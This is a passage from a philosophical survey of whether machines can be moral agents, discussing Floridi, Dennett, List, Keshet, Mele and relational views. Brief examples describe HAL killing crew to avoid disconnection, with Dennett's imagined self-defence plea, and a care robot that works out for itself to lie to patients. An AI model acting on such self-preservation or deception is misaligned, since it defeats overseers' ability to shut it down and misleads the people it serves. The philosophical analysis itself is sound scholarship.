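If Menace stops being an agent when someone opens the matchboxes, it seems that people can get any answer they like by choosing the right level of abstraction. For example, a company could make its spam filter a moral agent by keeping the code secret, then make it a tool again by publishing the code. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (2012) argues that there are no natural levels of abstraction, and that the one at which Floridi and Sanders find moral agents is too artificial and too simple to capture morality. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri also object to making agency depend on which level someone chooses.

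Floridi and Sanders can reply that stating one's level of abstraction does not make every description equally good, because levels can be compared by how informative they are, how well they explain a system's behaviour and whether they fit the data. Sullins also points out that at a low enough level an observer would see only the mechanical workings of human bodies, and people would not count as agents either. Critics who insist on judging a robot by its internal workings must therefore explain why we should not judge people the same way.

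This seems to be a good answer to the charge that any level will do. But the best level still depends on what one wants to know. The user's level is probably best for deciding whether to trust a spam filter with important mail. For deciding whether an agent deserves blame, it would be strange to prefer a level that left out what the agent knew and was trying to do.

### Whether the criteria admit too much

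Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, points out that an octopus's tentacles also meet the three criteria. He rejects the view that existing AI systems are agents in a way comparable to humans and other organisms. SmartPaint is a paint whose electrical properties change when it detects vibrations that could crack the structure underneath. Floridi and Sanders themselves accept that it is an agent at one level of abstraction. A warning from the paint could save lives on a bridge, so it seems to be a moral agent as well.

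They also describe a computer game that uses something like Menace as the player's opponent. They say the program behaves unethically if it still loses after it has had enough time to learn, because players will find it too easy to beat and the game might not sell. That would make it a bad product, but hardly anyone would think it had done something wrong.

Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri trace the problem to the difference between behaviour and action. When a man drinks a glass of milk, his belief that it will quench his thirst both causes him to drink and makes sense of his drinking. A program that screens job applicants may reject someone unfairly, with serious consequences, but that doesn't show it has any idea of fairness. In their view, the program only processes information and responds to it, which is behaviour rather than action.

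Floridi and Sanders accept that their view enlarges the class of moral agents, and they think the view is worth holding despite this drawback. They also say that most things, such as the magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall, are not agents at any level of abstraction. But their criteria may still count some things as moral agents that are not.

Other philosophers have proposed accounts of agency that are more demanding or allow for degrees. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, responds to Floridi's later claim that systems like ChatGPT are agents without intelligence by proposing to reserve the word "agent" for systems that things can be "up to". Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, gives each system a profile of how goal-directed and autonomous it is, and how far it can affect the world directly, plan for the long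 term and act for reasons. On an account like this, a spam filter and a care robot might both have some agency, but the robot would have much more. This fits the examples better than a test that puts them in the same class, although a high degree of agency would not by itself make the robot a *moral* agent.

Sullins's account does better on some of these cases. We can explain what an octopus's tentacle or a coat of paint does without assuming that it has a duty to anyone. But whether a robot meets his second requirement depends on who is explaining its behaviour. Mr Hughes's family may be unable to explain what the care robot does without mentioning its intentions, while its engineers may easily explain it without mentioning them.

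### Whether agency without responsibility is agency in name only

On the usual definition, a moral agent is something that can be responsible for what it does. This is one reason Brey prefers to call artefacts "moral factors". A critic might say that Floridi and Sanders have changed the meaning of "agent". They reply that Oedipus, the toddler and the rescue dog are moral agents without being responsible.

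The first two examples don't help Floridi and Sanders much. Oedipus was not responsible for killing his father, but he could be responsible for other things, such as breaking a promise. The toddler cannot deserve blame yet, but her parents tell her off partly so that she will grow into someone who can. A spam filter is in neither position. The dog is a better comparison, but many people would say it had done something good without calling it a moral agent. We can also say that an earthquake was terrible without blaming it, and Floridi and Sanders do not count earthquakes as agents. They have shown only that moral assessment does not always involve blame, which few of their critics would deny.

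The word "agent" also seems to make little difference in practice. Engineers would repair, isolate or delete a dangerous program whether or not anyone called it a moral agent. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* suggests that one benefit of treating AI systems as agents is that it shifts attention to the qualities of the systems themselves. If a hospital's software keeps sending patients home too early, it may be more useful to ask what the software has learned than to argue about which programmer to blame. But Johnson could agree, since she also thinks people should assess what computers do. She also gives the same answer as Floridi and Sanders on whether a computer deserves blame.

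### Machines that rewrite their own programs

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, ask whether a machine that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. They use levels of abstraction to argue against Floridi and Sanders. The user and the designer see the same machine at different levels, and only the designer can see the table that controls its behaviour. If the machine cannot modify this table, the designer can see a clear difference between the machine and a human being. Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that such a machine is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour.

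Grodzinsky and colleagues then consider a machine that can completely modify its table and is capable of a kind of learning and a kind of intentionality. They argue that even if this machine meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency, its designer still has a strong moral responsibility for what it does.

Floridi and Sanders could accept most of this. They say only that the machine is accountable, and the person who built it can still be to blame when it is the source of a harm. They also think that people have special responsibilities for the artificial agents they create. But they hope that accepting machines as sources of evil will make people less inclined to insist on finding a human culprit. Grodzinsky and colleagues would say that we can usually hold the designer responsible for a machine that rewrites itself. Johnson took much the same view of the worm that learned how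 to infect computers.

Grodzinsky and colleagues assign the designer "full" responsibility for the machine with the fixed table, but only "strong" responsibility for the one that can rewrite its table. If "strong" is meant to be less than "full", it isn't clear who bears the remaining responsibility. Floridi and Sanders would not assign it to the machine unless the machine had the right intentional states. Sullins might, if the machine also behaved as though it had a duty to the people it could harm.

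## The view that a machine could become responsible by gaining the right capacities

Floridi and Sanders hold that an agent deserves blame only if it has the right intentional states, such as knowing what it is doing. In *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997, republished in 2020 as *Did HAL Commit Murder?*), Daniel Dennett had already asked whether a machine could have such states. HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills an astronaut and three hibernating crewmen when it faces disconnection. Dennett asked whether HAL met the same standard that courts apply to people. He thought that a machine could meet it, although none at the time did.

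### HAL's guilty mind

In 1981 a malfunctioning robot arm at a Kawasaki factory in Japan pushed a repairman against another machine, which crushed him to death. Machines kill workers somewhere every day, but this death made the news in Philadelphia. Dennett suggests that people were interested in it because they could imagine a robot having evil intentions.

English and American law distinguishes murder from an accident partly by *mens rea*, or a guilty mind. Killers have a guilty mind if they acted with a certain purpose or belief, or were negligent. They do not have to feel anything. Courts don't excuse killers for being cold-blooded, and Dennett thinks the unemotional Mr Spock of *Star Trek* could be guilty of murder.

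Some programs already have simple versions of purposes and beliefs. In 1996 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the first game of their match. Dennett calls Deep Blue an *intentional system*, because people can predict and explain its moves by attributing beliefs and desires to it. He also credits it with the win, because its designers did not find the winning moves. They did not beat Kasparov, just as Kasparov's teachers did not beat Deep Blue when he went on to win the match.

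Deep Blue could not deserve blame, though, because it can do nothing wrong on a chessboard, not even cheat. A human grandmaster might be to blame for winning a game if he could have saved someone's life by losing it. To be in his position, Deep Blue would have to know about a world in which lives and promises matter. It would also need *higher-order intentionality*, or beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. Dennett considers this necessary for moral responsibility. Deep Blue avoids searching the same line of play twice, but only because its designers built in that policy. It cannot notice a bad habit in its own play and decide to correct it. HAL seems able to do something like this, since it tells the crew that it cannot rid itself of a suspicion about the mission.

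Dennett also thought that HAL would need some understanding of human life, though not much, because people hold one another responsible even when they are quite obtuse. He expected a robot to acquire this understanding through years of learning in a body, and bet on Cog, a humanoid robot that engineers at MIT were building. Language models have since learned a lot about people from text without having a body, so a body now seems less necessary than he expected. This doesn't affect his main argument, because he said that a body was only a practical requirement.

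A machine with all these capacities could still have an excuse. Dennett considers three that courts accept from people. HAL might have gone insane, or its makers might have brainwashed it so that it could no longer respond to new evidence or be "moved by reasons", or it might have acted under duress. If Dennett were defending HAL in court, he would argue that disconnecting it was an assault, and that HAL may not have known the crew could switch it on again, so it killed in what it took to be self-defence. Only something that could be guilty needs an excuse, so nobody would make this plea for the robot arm at Kawasaki.

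### List's test for free will

Dennett's essay on HAL has little to say about free will, which many philosophers consider a condition of responsibility. Christian List, who had argued with Philip Pettit that companies can be responsible, applies an approach inspired by Dennett's to free will in *Can AI systems have free will?* He proposes that anything has free will if it meets three conditions:

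- *Intentional agency*: it acts towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: it has more than one course of action open to it.
- *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List takes these conditions from the way people ordinarily judge one another. A judge deciding whether a defendant acted freely asks, for example, whether he was planning a murder or sleepwalking, not whether he broke the laws of nature or chose his own childhood.

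The delivery robot that stops for a fallen pedestrian has causal control if it would have driven on without the aim of helping, and if with that aim it would also have stopped in similar circumstances, such as on wet pavement instead of icy. It lacks causal control if the best explanation of its stopping is some detail of its circuits that has no systematic connection with its aims.

List would apply the same conditions to software, and he discusses the worry that a language model may have no stable beliefs because it can give different answers to the same question. He cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that accurate beliefs might help a model predict text, just as they help people plan a journey. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found parts of language models that reliably represented places and dates. List doesn't claim that any present system has free will, but he rejects the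 objection that a chatbot cannot be free because it acts only when prompted. A hibernating animal is inactive for months, but it is still an agent when it wakes up.

List disagrees with Dennett about machines as simple as a thermostat or a chess computer. We can describe a chess computer as choosing the move that best serves its goals, but we can describe it equally well as following a fixed rule from each position to the next. List therefore thinks it would be an over-interpretation to credit the computer with free will. People are different, because we would have no hope of explaining why they vote or keep their promises without describing them as making choices.

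List treats a good explanation as evidence of free will, not as what free will consists in, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. He can therefore say that free will does not depend on how good people are at explaining things. If an engineer found a simple rule behind a robot's behaviour, the robot would not lose its free will, because the engineer would have discovered that it never had any.

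### Choices on deterministic hardware

A computer's hardware is usually deterministic, meaning its exact state at one moment fixes what it does next, so it is hard to see how such a machine could have alternatives. List answers that a possibility can be ruled out under one description of a system but open under another.

Suppose the delivery robot has seen the pedestrian and is running ten minutes late. An enormous number of exact circuit states fit that description, but for simplicity suppose there are only four, A, B, C and D. The laws governing the circuits ensure that the robot stops if it is in A or B and drives on if it is in C or D. But the description fits all four states, so under that description the robot might stop or drive on. List argues that this is the relevant description because agents, not their circuits, make choices.

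An obvious objection is that the second possibility only reflects ignorance. Someone who watched a chess game but could see only the columns would also think that some moves were random. List would reply that we describe agents in terms of beliefs and goals because that description explains what they do, not because we lack a better one. The same is true of people, since nobody would explain an election by describing the voters' neurons.

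This is a good reply to the complaint about ignorance, but it doesn't show that open alternatives matter much by themselves. The description "She tossed the coin" also leaves two outcomes open, but the coin doesn't choose between them. The robot differs from the coin only if it also has goals and control, so List's other two conditions matter more than this one.

Some philosophers reject the reply because they think it is unfair to blame the robot for driving on unless it could have stopped while in state C. They would say the same about people if human brains are deterministic too. Compatibilists disagree, since they think people can be free even if determinism is true. In a recent survey that List cites, nearly 60 per cent of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. Not all compatibilists think freedom requires alternatives. When Martin Luther refused to renounce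 his criticism of the Church, he supposedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other". Dennett took him at his word and still counted the refusal as free. List thinks Luther could have given in, but not without abandoning his values.

List thinks responsibility requires more than free will. Great apes probably meet his three conditions for free will, but they largely lack the capacity for moral thought. A robot would also need that capacity to be responsible, though on his view it would not have to be conscious to have free will. His account therefore removes one obstacle to robot responsibility without showing that any robot is responsible.

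### PERI and the problem of chance

Bringsjord denies that a robot could ever overcome this obstacle. His robot PERI, which holds a globe, acts only as its program or chance determines. Reasoning first would not help, because PERI follows a "prover" that deduces what to do from rules that people wrote, as Simon (2020) explains in *A Lack Intentionality of and Free Will in Robots*.

Sullins mentions a philosopher, Joseph Emile Nadeau, who drew the opposite conclusion about machines of this sort. Nadeau held that an act is free only if the agent has fully thought out the reasons for it, and that only a strictly logical theorem prover can do that. Since human brains do not work this way, he thought robots could be the first truly moral agents on earth. His view is strange, but it shows how much the verdict on PERI depends on what "free" means.

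Sullins replied that Bringsjord's argument would excuse people too. When a woman returns a wallet she found, her genes and upbringing, or a chance event in her brain, may have determined what she did. Anyone who thinks she deserves thanks must therefore think that a person can be responsible for an act that has causes.

List's account suggests that the causes that matter are the agent's own goals. The woman returned the wallet because she wanted its owner to have it back, and she would have kept it if she had not cared. PERI probably fails this test, because it drops the globe when it is programmed to, and mentioning its goals would add nothing to the explanation. Bringsjord could therefore be right about PERI but wrong about more sophisticated robots.

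If he insisted that people can start a chain of events that is neither caused nor random, he would need evidence that they have this power, and no experiment with PERI could provide it. Neuroscientists may one day discover whether human decisions are deterministic. But discoveries about brains or robots will not settle whether a decision can be both deterministic and free, because that is partly a question about what "free" should mean.

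### Whether language models own what they say

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, the engineer Joseph Keshet objects to language models in particular. His argument has five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Such an agent must have *intrinsic intentionality* and be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
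4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard actions as their own, so they lack free will in this sense.
5. Language models are therefore not the kind of thing that can be morally responsible.

A state has intrinsic intentionality if it is about something for the subject who has it. A person who thinks she sees a dog in the yard has a thought about a dog, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people use it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is broken rather than mistaken. Keshet thinks a model's outputs are like the thermometer's reading. He also thinks a model cannot make a promise, because it has no point of view from which it could later recognise that it had kept or broken one.

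Much of Keshet's case for the fourth step concerns how models produce text. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose a student asks whether to report a friend who cheated in an exam, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 60 per cent and "No" 40 per cent. The software then picks one at random with those probabilities, so if the student asked ten times, about six of the answers would probably be "Yes". Keshet argues that this procedure, called sampling, adds randomness but not authorship.

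That is surely right, but a defender of the model can say that the choice happens before sampling. If the model chooses anything, it does so in the calculation that made "Yes" more probable than "No". Developers can also remove the randomness by setting the software to take the most probable token every time.

Keshet thinks that this calculation only reflects statistical patterns in language because of how models are trained. He says that they learn to predict the next token in text written mostly by people, that the correct earlier tokens are always supplied, and that sampling plays no part. This is a fair description of pretraining, the first stage. But developers usually go on to train chatbots and reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model samples its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable.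 So for most current systems, sampling is part of training, and a model learns partly from the results of what it has written.

The mistake matters less than it might seem, because reinforcement learning does not give a machine intrinsic intentionality. Menace, the matchbox machine, also learned from the results of its own moves, and the beads meant nothing to the matchboxes. Reinforcement learning does weaken Keshet's reason for thinking that models lack intrinsic intentionality, since their answers no longer reflect only patterns in the text they were trained to predict. Even in pretraining, a model might learn to predict text by forming something like beliefs, as Levinstein and Herrmann suggest.

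Keshet also cites John Searle, who held that manipulating symbols according to rules is not enough for understanding, and Stevan Harnad, who asked how symbols could mean anything to a system that connects them only with other symbols. Such a system would be like a person trying to learn a language from a dictionary written entirely in that language. Giving a robot a camera might solve Harnad's problem, but Keshet objects that models which process images still rely too heavily on text and often describe things that aren't there. Engineers may be able to correct that fault, so it counts against present models more than against robots in general. Searle's argument is broader because it would apply to any computer program.

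Keshet also points out that a model may say in one conversation that people should keep their promises and defend breaking them in another. People contradict themselves too, but they can notice the conflict and withdraw one of the claims. Keshet says that models cannot do this, and he cites experiments in which the models' moral reasoning differed from humans'. Researchers could check whether a model that makes a promise later keeps it under pressure, or admits breaking it.

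Probably no such result would change Keshet's mind. He considers the functionalist view that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, and replies that even the right organisation would not show that a machine's states meant anything *for the machine*. If he means that the machine must be conscious, his objection depends on whether responsibility requires consciousness. If he means that it must have something else, he needs to say how we know that other people have it. In any case, his conclusion applies only to models that produce text in this way, so Dennett and List could accept it and still think that a different machine might be responsible.

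### Mele's cases of brainwashing and design

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä notice a pattern in many objections to robot responsibility. A philosopher says that robots lack some capacity, such as the ability to suffer, and roboticists reply that they can build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this exchange by supposing that robots have all the capacities in question, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to criticise their own values. They argue that the robots might still not be responsible, because engineers gave them these capacities.

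Alfred Mele describes two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is equally talented, but after years of reflection she has decided that other things in life matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he has a team of brainwashers secretly replace her values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life when she thinks about it. Mele says that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are now alike in every relevant way. If he is right, autonomy depends on a person's history as well as on her present capacities.

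A robot differs from Beth in that it had no earlier values for anyone to erase. Mele's zygote case, which Zacharus Gudmunsen's thesis *Artificial Moral Agency* discusses at length, is closer to a robot's situation. A being called Diana knows all the laws of nature and the exact state of a deterministic universe. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time, so she assembles a zygote, atom by atom, that will grow into a man who brings it about. The man, Ernie, is rational and self-controlled, and he acts after careful deliberation. The argument based on the case runs roughly as follows:

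1. Ernie is not responsible for what he does, because of the way Diana made him.
2. As far as responsibility is concerned, there is no significant difference between how Ernie's zygote came to exist and how any ordinary zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible for anything.

Philosophers mostly use such cases to argue against compatibilism, a style of argument that *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes as common. Derk Pereboom gives a similar case in which neuroscientists program a man named Plum at the start of his life, so that he often reasons selfishly and eventually kills someone called White. Pereboom argues that it makes no difference whether the programming happens a few seconds or forty years before the murder.

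### Whether a robot's history excuses it

To avoid concluding that nobody is responsible, Hakli and Mäkelä say that being determined rules out autonomy only when an agent is determined in the *wrong way*. Following Mele, they call a value "compelled" if an agent cannot get rid of it and did not arrange to be stuck with it. Even a robot that learns from experience needs an aim, such as a reward function that scores how well it is doing, because without one it would neither act nor learn. The engineers choose this aim, the robot cannot get rid of it, and it influences everything the robot learns afterwards. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), their later paper, likewise concludes that robots' history would deprive them of autonomy even if they had every capacity that moral agency requires.

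Hakli and Mäkelä imagine a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he begins to feel uneasy, gives up almost everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could change its values in this way.

People have some values of this kind too. *Artificial Moral Agency* mentions that humans cannot help wanting sugar and salt, because evolution gave them these desires. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that a compelled value need not come from another agent, so they apparently must count these desires as compelled. They could reply that people can give up far more of their values than robots can. But this reply is about what robots can do, not where they came from, and a robot that could change as the mercenary did would refute it. They also grant that robots can adopt whichever values have the best reasons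 behind them, which fits awkwardly with this reply.

Some compatibilists deny that history matters at all. Harry Frankfurt says that circumstances beyond our control make all of us what we are, and that responsibility depends on what we are, not on how we became that way. Gary Watson sees no relevant difference between a person determined by nature and one determined by a designer. Dennett takes a similar view in his essay on HAL. He imagines programmers writing a complete artificial mind by hand, with false memories of a human life, and says that it would have the same moral standing as a real person with the same abilities. If they are right, the brainwashed Beth is as responsible for her new life as Ann is for hers, which many people find hard to believe.

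John Martin Fischer avoids that problem by treating the two cases differently. Beth is not responsible, because the brainwashers bypassed a way of thinking that was already hers. Ernie had no earlier way of thinking to bypass, since Diana created him, and the way he reasons is his own. Mele himself expects compatibilists to say that Ernie is free. A robot is more like Ernie than like Beth, so on Fischer's view Beth's case does not count against a robot's being responsible.

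Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias offer a way to excuse Ernie without excusing everyone. They argue that responsibility depends on an act's *causal source*, the earlier cause with the strongest and most reliable connection to it. When a woman decides to go home, her decision is normally the source of her going, because she would have gone in many different circumstances if she had decided to, and would not have gone if she had decided against it. The source of Ernie's act, however, is Diana's plan. *Artificial Moral Agency* adapts this account and proposes that an agent is not responsible for an act whose causal source is something another agent did. The thesis concludes that most designed machines fail this condition, but that a machine could meet it if the source of its behaviour were something like artificial evolution. In a separate paper, *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) argues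 that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility.

This seems a better historical argument against robot responsibility than Hakli and Mäkelä's, because it allows for differences between robots. Diana foresaw everything that Ernie would do, but no engineer can foresee everything a robot will do. If the makers of a care robot program it to lie to patients who ask about dead relatives, they are the source of the lie, but this is less clear if the robot works out for itself that lying keeps patients calm. Oddly, though, the proposal implies that two robots could have the same values and reason in the same way, yet only one would be responsible, because an engineer chose the other's values while the responsible robot acquired its values through a process that nobody steered.

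Engineers could investigate part of this by training several copies of the care robot with slightly different rewards and checking whether the lying depended more on the rewards or on how each robot reasoned about its patients. But no experiment could show whether Ernie deserves blame, because philosophers who agree on every fact about him still disagree on whether he does.

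## The view that moral agency depends on how people treat machines

Philosophers who hold the relational view think disputes like the one over Ernie drag on because everyone is examining the wrong thing. They would look more at the relationships in which people resent, thank and forgive one another, and less at Ernie or a robot's software. Most versions of the view start from P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), a lecture on free will that never mentions machines.

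### Strawson on resentment

If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you will resent it far less. Strawson takes this to show how much people care about the attitudes behind one another's actions. They expect some goodwill from others and resent it when they don't get it. Indignation is the same reaction on someone else's behalf, and people who feel guilty are demanding that goodwill of themselves.

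Two kinds of plea can soften resentment. Some, such as "he didn't know" or "he was pushed", are about the injury. They suggest that the man who hurt you bore you no ill will, and you go on treating him as a responsible adult. Others, such as "he's only a child", are about the person. If you accept one, you stop making the ordinary demand on him and take what Strawson calls the *objective attitude*. You then see him as someone to manage, treat, train or perhaps avoid. You may pity him, fear him or even love him in some ways, but you cannot resent him. You can fight or negotiate with him, but you cannot quarrel or reason with him.

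When you blame or resent someone, you still regard him as a member of the moral community, the people who make demands of one another and answer to them. You withdraw some goodwill because he has violated those demands. If you take a wholly objective attitude to him, you no longer think of him as someone who could violate them.

Strawson wanted to settle a dispute about determinism between those who, like Smart, justified blame by its effects and those who replied that desert requires a freedom that determinism would rule out. He thought the first side had forgotten that blame expresses how people feel about being wronged, and that the second had tried to make up for this omission with metaphysics. When parents excuse a small child, their reason isn't that her behaviour has causes and theirs does not. People also couldn't give up resentment and gratitude on the strength of a theory, since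 these attitudes come with human relationships. People can criticise particular reactions, but in Strawson's view the framework as a whole "neither calls for, nor permits, an external 'rational' justification".

### Which attitude a robot calls for

The objective attitude seems ideally suited to robots. Engineers train a robot, its owner manages it, and a cautious pedestrian may avoid it. Strawson says we take this attitude when someone cannot take part in ordinary relationships, perhaps because he lives in a world of delusion or has no moral sense. These are facts about the person, so one can read Strawson as offering a way to identify the capacities that matter, namely those a being needs to quarrel, apologise and forgive. Darwall's account of claims and demands develops this side of Strawson. On this reading, a robot would need those capacities to count as a moral agent.

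The relational view of robots needs a more radical reading of Strawson, on which a being is responsible because people are ready to hold it responsible, and no further fact about the being makes them right to do so. Strawson's remarks about young children give this reading some support. Parents treat a child partly as someone to train and partly as someone who can be grateful or ashamed, in a balance that shifts as she grows. He describes these early exchanges as rehearsals that gradually turn into true performances. A robot that people scolded and thanked for long enough might make the same transition, but the child also comes to understand what her parents are saying to her. If she never did, they would eventually stop treating her as someone who could be grateful or ashamed.

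One part of Strawson's argument does not apply to robots. He thought it useless to ask whether people should stop resenting one another, because they can't. But people can easily stop resenting a robot, or never start. Strawson adds that if people could choose such attitudes, they could do so rationally only by assessing the "gains and losses to human life". Bryson reasons in much the same way about whether to hold robots responsible, and concludes that people should not.

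### Coeckelbergh on appearances

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh thinks it is hopeless to look for a robot's inner states. On what he calls the standard account, a moral agent must choose freely and know right from wrong, both of which require consciousness. But people deal with their colleagues based on how they appear, without checking whether they are conscious. In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, Coeckelbergh (2009) proposes that people deal with robots in the same way. They are justified in holding a robot responsible to the extent that it appears to have the relevant capacities, whether or not it really has them. He calls this responsibility *virtual* and remains agnostic about the robot's inner states.

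The test is hard to pass because the robot must resemble a free, rational and self-conscious person, and should also seem morally sensitive and imaginative. Coeckelbergh thought that no robot of the time came close, that pets did not qualify either, and that some human beings would sometimes fail. He said people should blame a robot's users and designers until it passed. He wrote this long before chatbots could respond to questions about their bad advice with an explanation and an apology, so more machines might pass now.

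The spam filters that Floridi and Sanders count as moral agents would certainly fail this test. Coeckelbergh shares their wish to avoid questions about minds, but he objects that they replace one hidden reality with another by telling people that a dog or a robot is really a system at some level of abstraction. He would rather start from what people experience when they meet a dog or a robot. For example, a speed bump and a humanoid robot may both make a driver slow down, but only the robot seems to be doing something to her.

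Coeckelbergh compares social life to the theatre, where the audience judges an actor's grief by the performance and doesn't ask whether the actor is really sad. He thinks courts similarly reconstruct a crime from how things appear.

But courts treat appearances as evidence of something else, such as what a defendant knew. Suppose a jury convicts a nurse of poisoning a patient, and a year later a pharmacist admits that he mislabelled the bottle. Nobody would say that the nurse was guilty until the pharmacist confessed. Coeckelbergh can reply that the confession is one more appearance, and he says that some reconstructions are more adequate than others. But the obvious reason to prefer the later reconstruction is that it is a better guide to what the nurse knew.

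Oddly, his view also implies that designers could make a robot responsible by making it act convincingly as if it had an inner life, without giving it one. A manufacturer that wanted to avoid blame for its robots' mistakes would then have good reason to hire designers who could do this.

### Gunkel on robots that are neither tools nor persons

David Gunkel agrees with Coeckelbergh that a list of properties is the wrong place to begin. In *Mind the gap* (2017), he discusses three developments that upset the usual way of assigning responsibility: autonomous technology, machine learning and social robots. He thinks social robots are troubling because they are neither instruments nor moral subjects. People do not treat a robot companion like a toaster or like a friend. He considers three responses: insisting that robots are still tools, giving machines moral standing of their own, or spreading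 responsibility over a network of people and machines.

In a more recent chapter, *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2026) object that criteria such as rationality and sentience have excluded marginalised human beings as well as animals and machines. The chapter is mainly about moral patients, meaning those who deserve moral consideration.

The relational view is harder to apply to moral agents than to recipients of moral concern. Someone can decide to be kind to a robot dog, and even promise to look after it, whatever abilities it lacks. But holding the dog responsible means expecting something from it, such as keeping a promise, and her decision can't make the dog do that.

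### Gogoshin on robots that follow the rules

Gogoshin follows Strawson in starting from people's practices. She argues that praise and blame respond to behaviour, which gives robots a definite condition to meet.

Suppose a man promises to help his friend move house but stays in a sports bar to see the end of a match. His friend finds out and resents it, and the sting of that resentment gives the man a reason to keep his next promise. But breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out, so the resentment isn't what made it wrong. Gogoshin concludes that blame works by attaching an unpleasant consequence to bad behaviour, and that it cannot directly teach anyone to care about the right reasons. People are even less discerning when they give praise. They thank a helpful stranger without asking whether he was trying to impress someone. She says that "we are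 programming one another" through such reactions.

If this is all that people require of one another, it would be unfair to require more of robots. Gogoshin therefore counts an agent as morally responsible if it has the capacity to follow the moral norms around it reliably. A robot with that capacity would also be a member of the moral community. It would not have to feel the sting of blame, which humans need to learn the rules, because it could have the rules built in. She suggests that some self-driving cars might already be said to have this capacity. She does not think such robots act *for* moral reasons (she calls the ability to do so moral autonomy), but she suspects that many human adults seldom do either.

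Gogoshin admits that blaming a robot might create a "blame vacuum", because the robot cannot feel guilty and the person it has hurt may get no satisfaction from confronting it. She replies, following Angela Smith, that an agent can be responsible even if it would never be appropriate to blame it openly. Some human wrongdoers, such as those struggling with addiction or mental disorder, may likewise be unable to make amends. For both cases she proposes "alternative accountability structures", institutions that would look after victims and help wrongdoers meet their obligations or meet them on their behalf. She adds that a robot that learned from people's disapproval might count as fully responsible on a view like Smart's, but her own test is reliable conduct.

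Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity to comply with them, even though others treat these adults as responsible. By this test, a man who had defrauded pensioners for thirty years would not be responsible for the fraud, while a robot that had never broken a moral norm would be responsible for its actions. This result is surprising because most people would blame the man more for having done it for so long.

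Her description of the practice is also open to doubt. People cannot see each other's reasons, but they constantly guess at them, and their guesses affect how much they blame, as when someone treads on their hand. If people respond to the will they think they see, the practice requires more than good behaviour, even if they often misjudge that will.

### Behdadi and Munthe on a different question

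In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe argue that the debate about what moral agency requires, and whether machines have it, has become confused and has little practical use. They propose asking instead how far people should include machines in practices that normally assume the participants are responsible agents.

If a patient falls while a care robot is helping her out of bed, the hospital could ask the robot for its record of the fall, and perhaps for its reasons for choosing to lift her. It could let the robot apologise to her, or decide that an apology must come from a person. It could adjust the robot's rating as it would a junior nurse's. The staff can consider each of these steps separately, without first agreeing on a definition of moral agency. They might also decide to leave the robot out of all of them, so Bryson could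 accept that this is the right question and still answer, as she usually does, that the robot should be left out.

When the staff consider whether to blame the robot, some will ask whether blame would do any good. Others will ask whether the robot deserves it, which brings back the older question of what the robot understood. In a doctoral thesis, Stenseke proposes a theory that bridges the approaches based on capacities and on practices.

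An account of moral agency that starts from social practice can also count against machines. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that language models have no place in the practice that makes speakers responsible for what they say. He borrows from the philosopher Robert Brandom the idea that people in conversation keep a kind of score of what each has committed to and is entitled to claim. If a friend tells you that the last train leaves at eleven but it left at ten, you can complain, and you will trust her less next time. If a chatbot tells you the same thing, it is up to you to check it and decide whether to rely on it, and you bear the consequences if you miss the train. The model has committed itself to nothing. Fenoglio thinks this would be true however capable the model was, because being committed is a position in a practice, not an ability.

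Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could put artificial systems in a position where others could challenge their claims, impose sanctions on them and withdraw their entitlements, and where the systems themselves would bear the consequences. Gogoshin and Fenoglio disagree about machines largely because Gogoshin describes people as enforcing rules of conduct, while Fenoglio describes them as exchanging commitments.

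### Whether a whole society could be mistaken

If moral agency depends only on how people treat a thing, the sow hanged at Savigny seems to have been a moral agent for as long as people in Burgundy treated her as one. Gins doubts that the court really blamed her, but some court could have, and most people would say that court was mistaken.

Torrance (2013), in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, develops this objection with a robot gardener whose owner treats it so harshly that it shows convincing signs of distress whenever the weeding goes badly. A *realist* thinks the questions of whether the robot is suffering and whether its owner is wronging it have correct answers, which everybody could get wrong. A *social-relationist* thinks there is no correct answer beyond the attitudes a society adopts. Torrance, a realist, argues that astronomers may disagree about how to recognise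 life on a distant planet, but their disagreement does not affect whether anything lives there.

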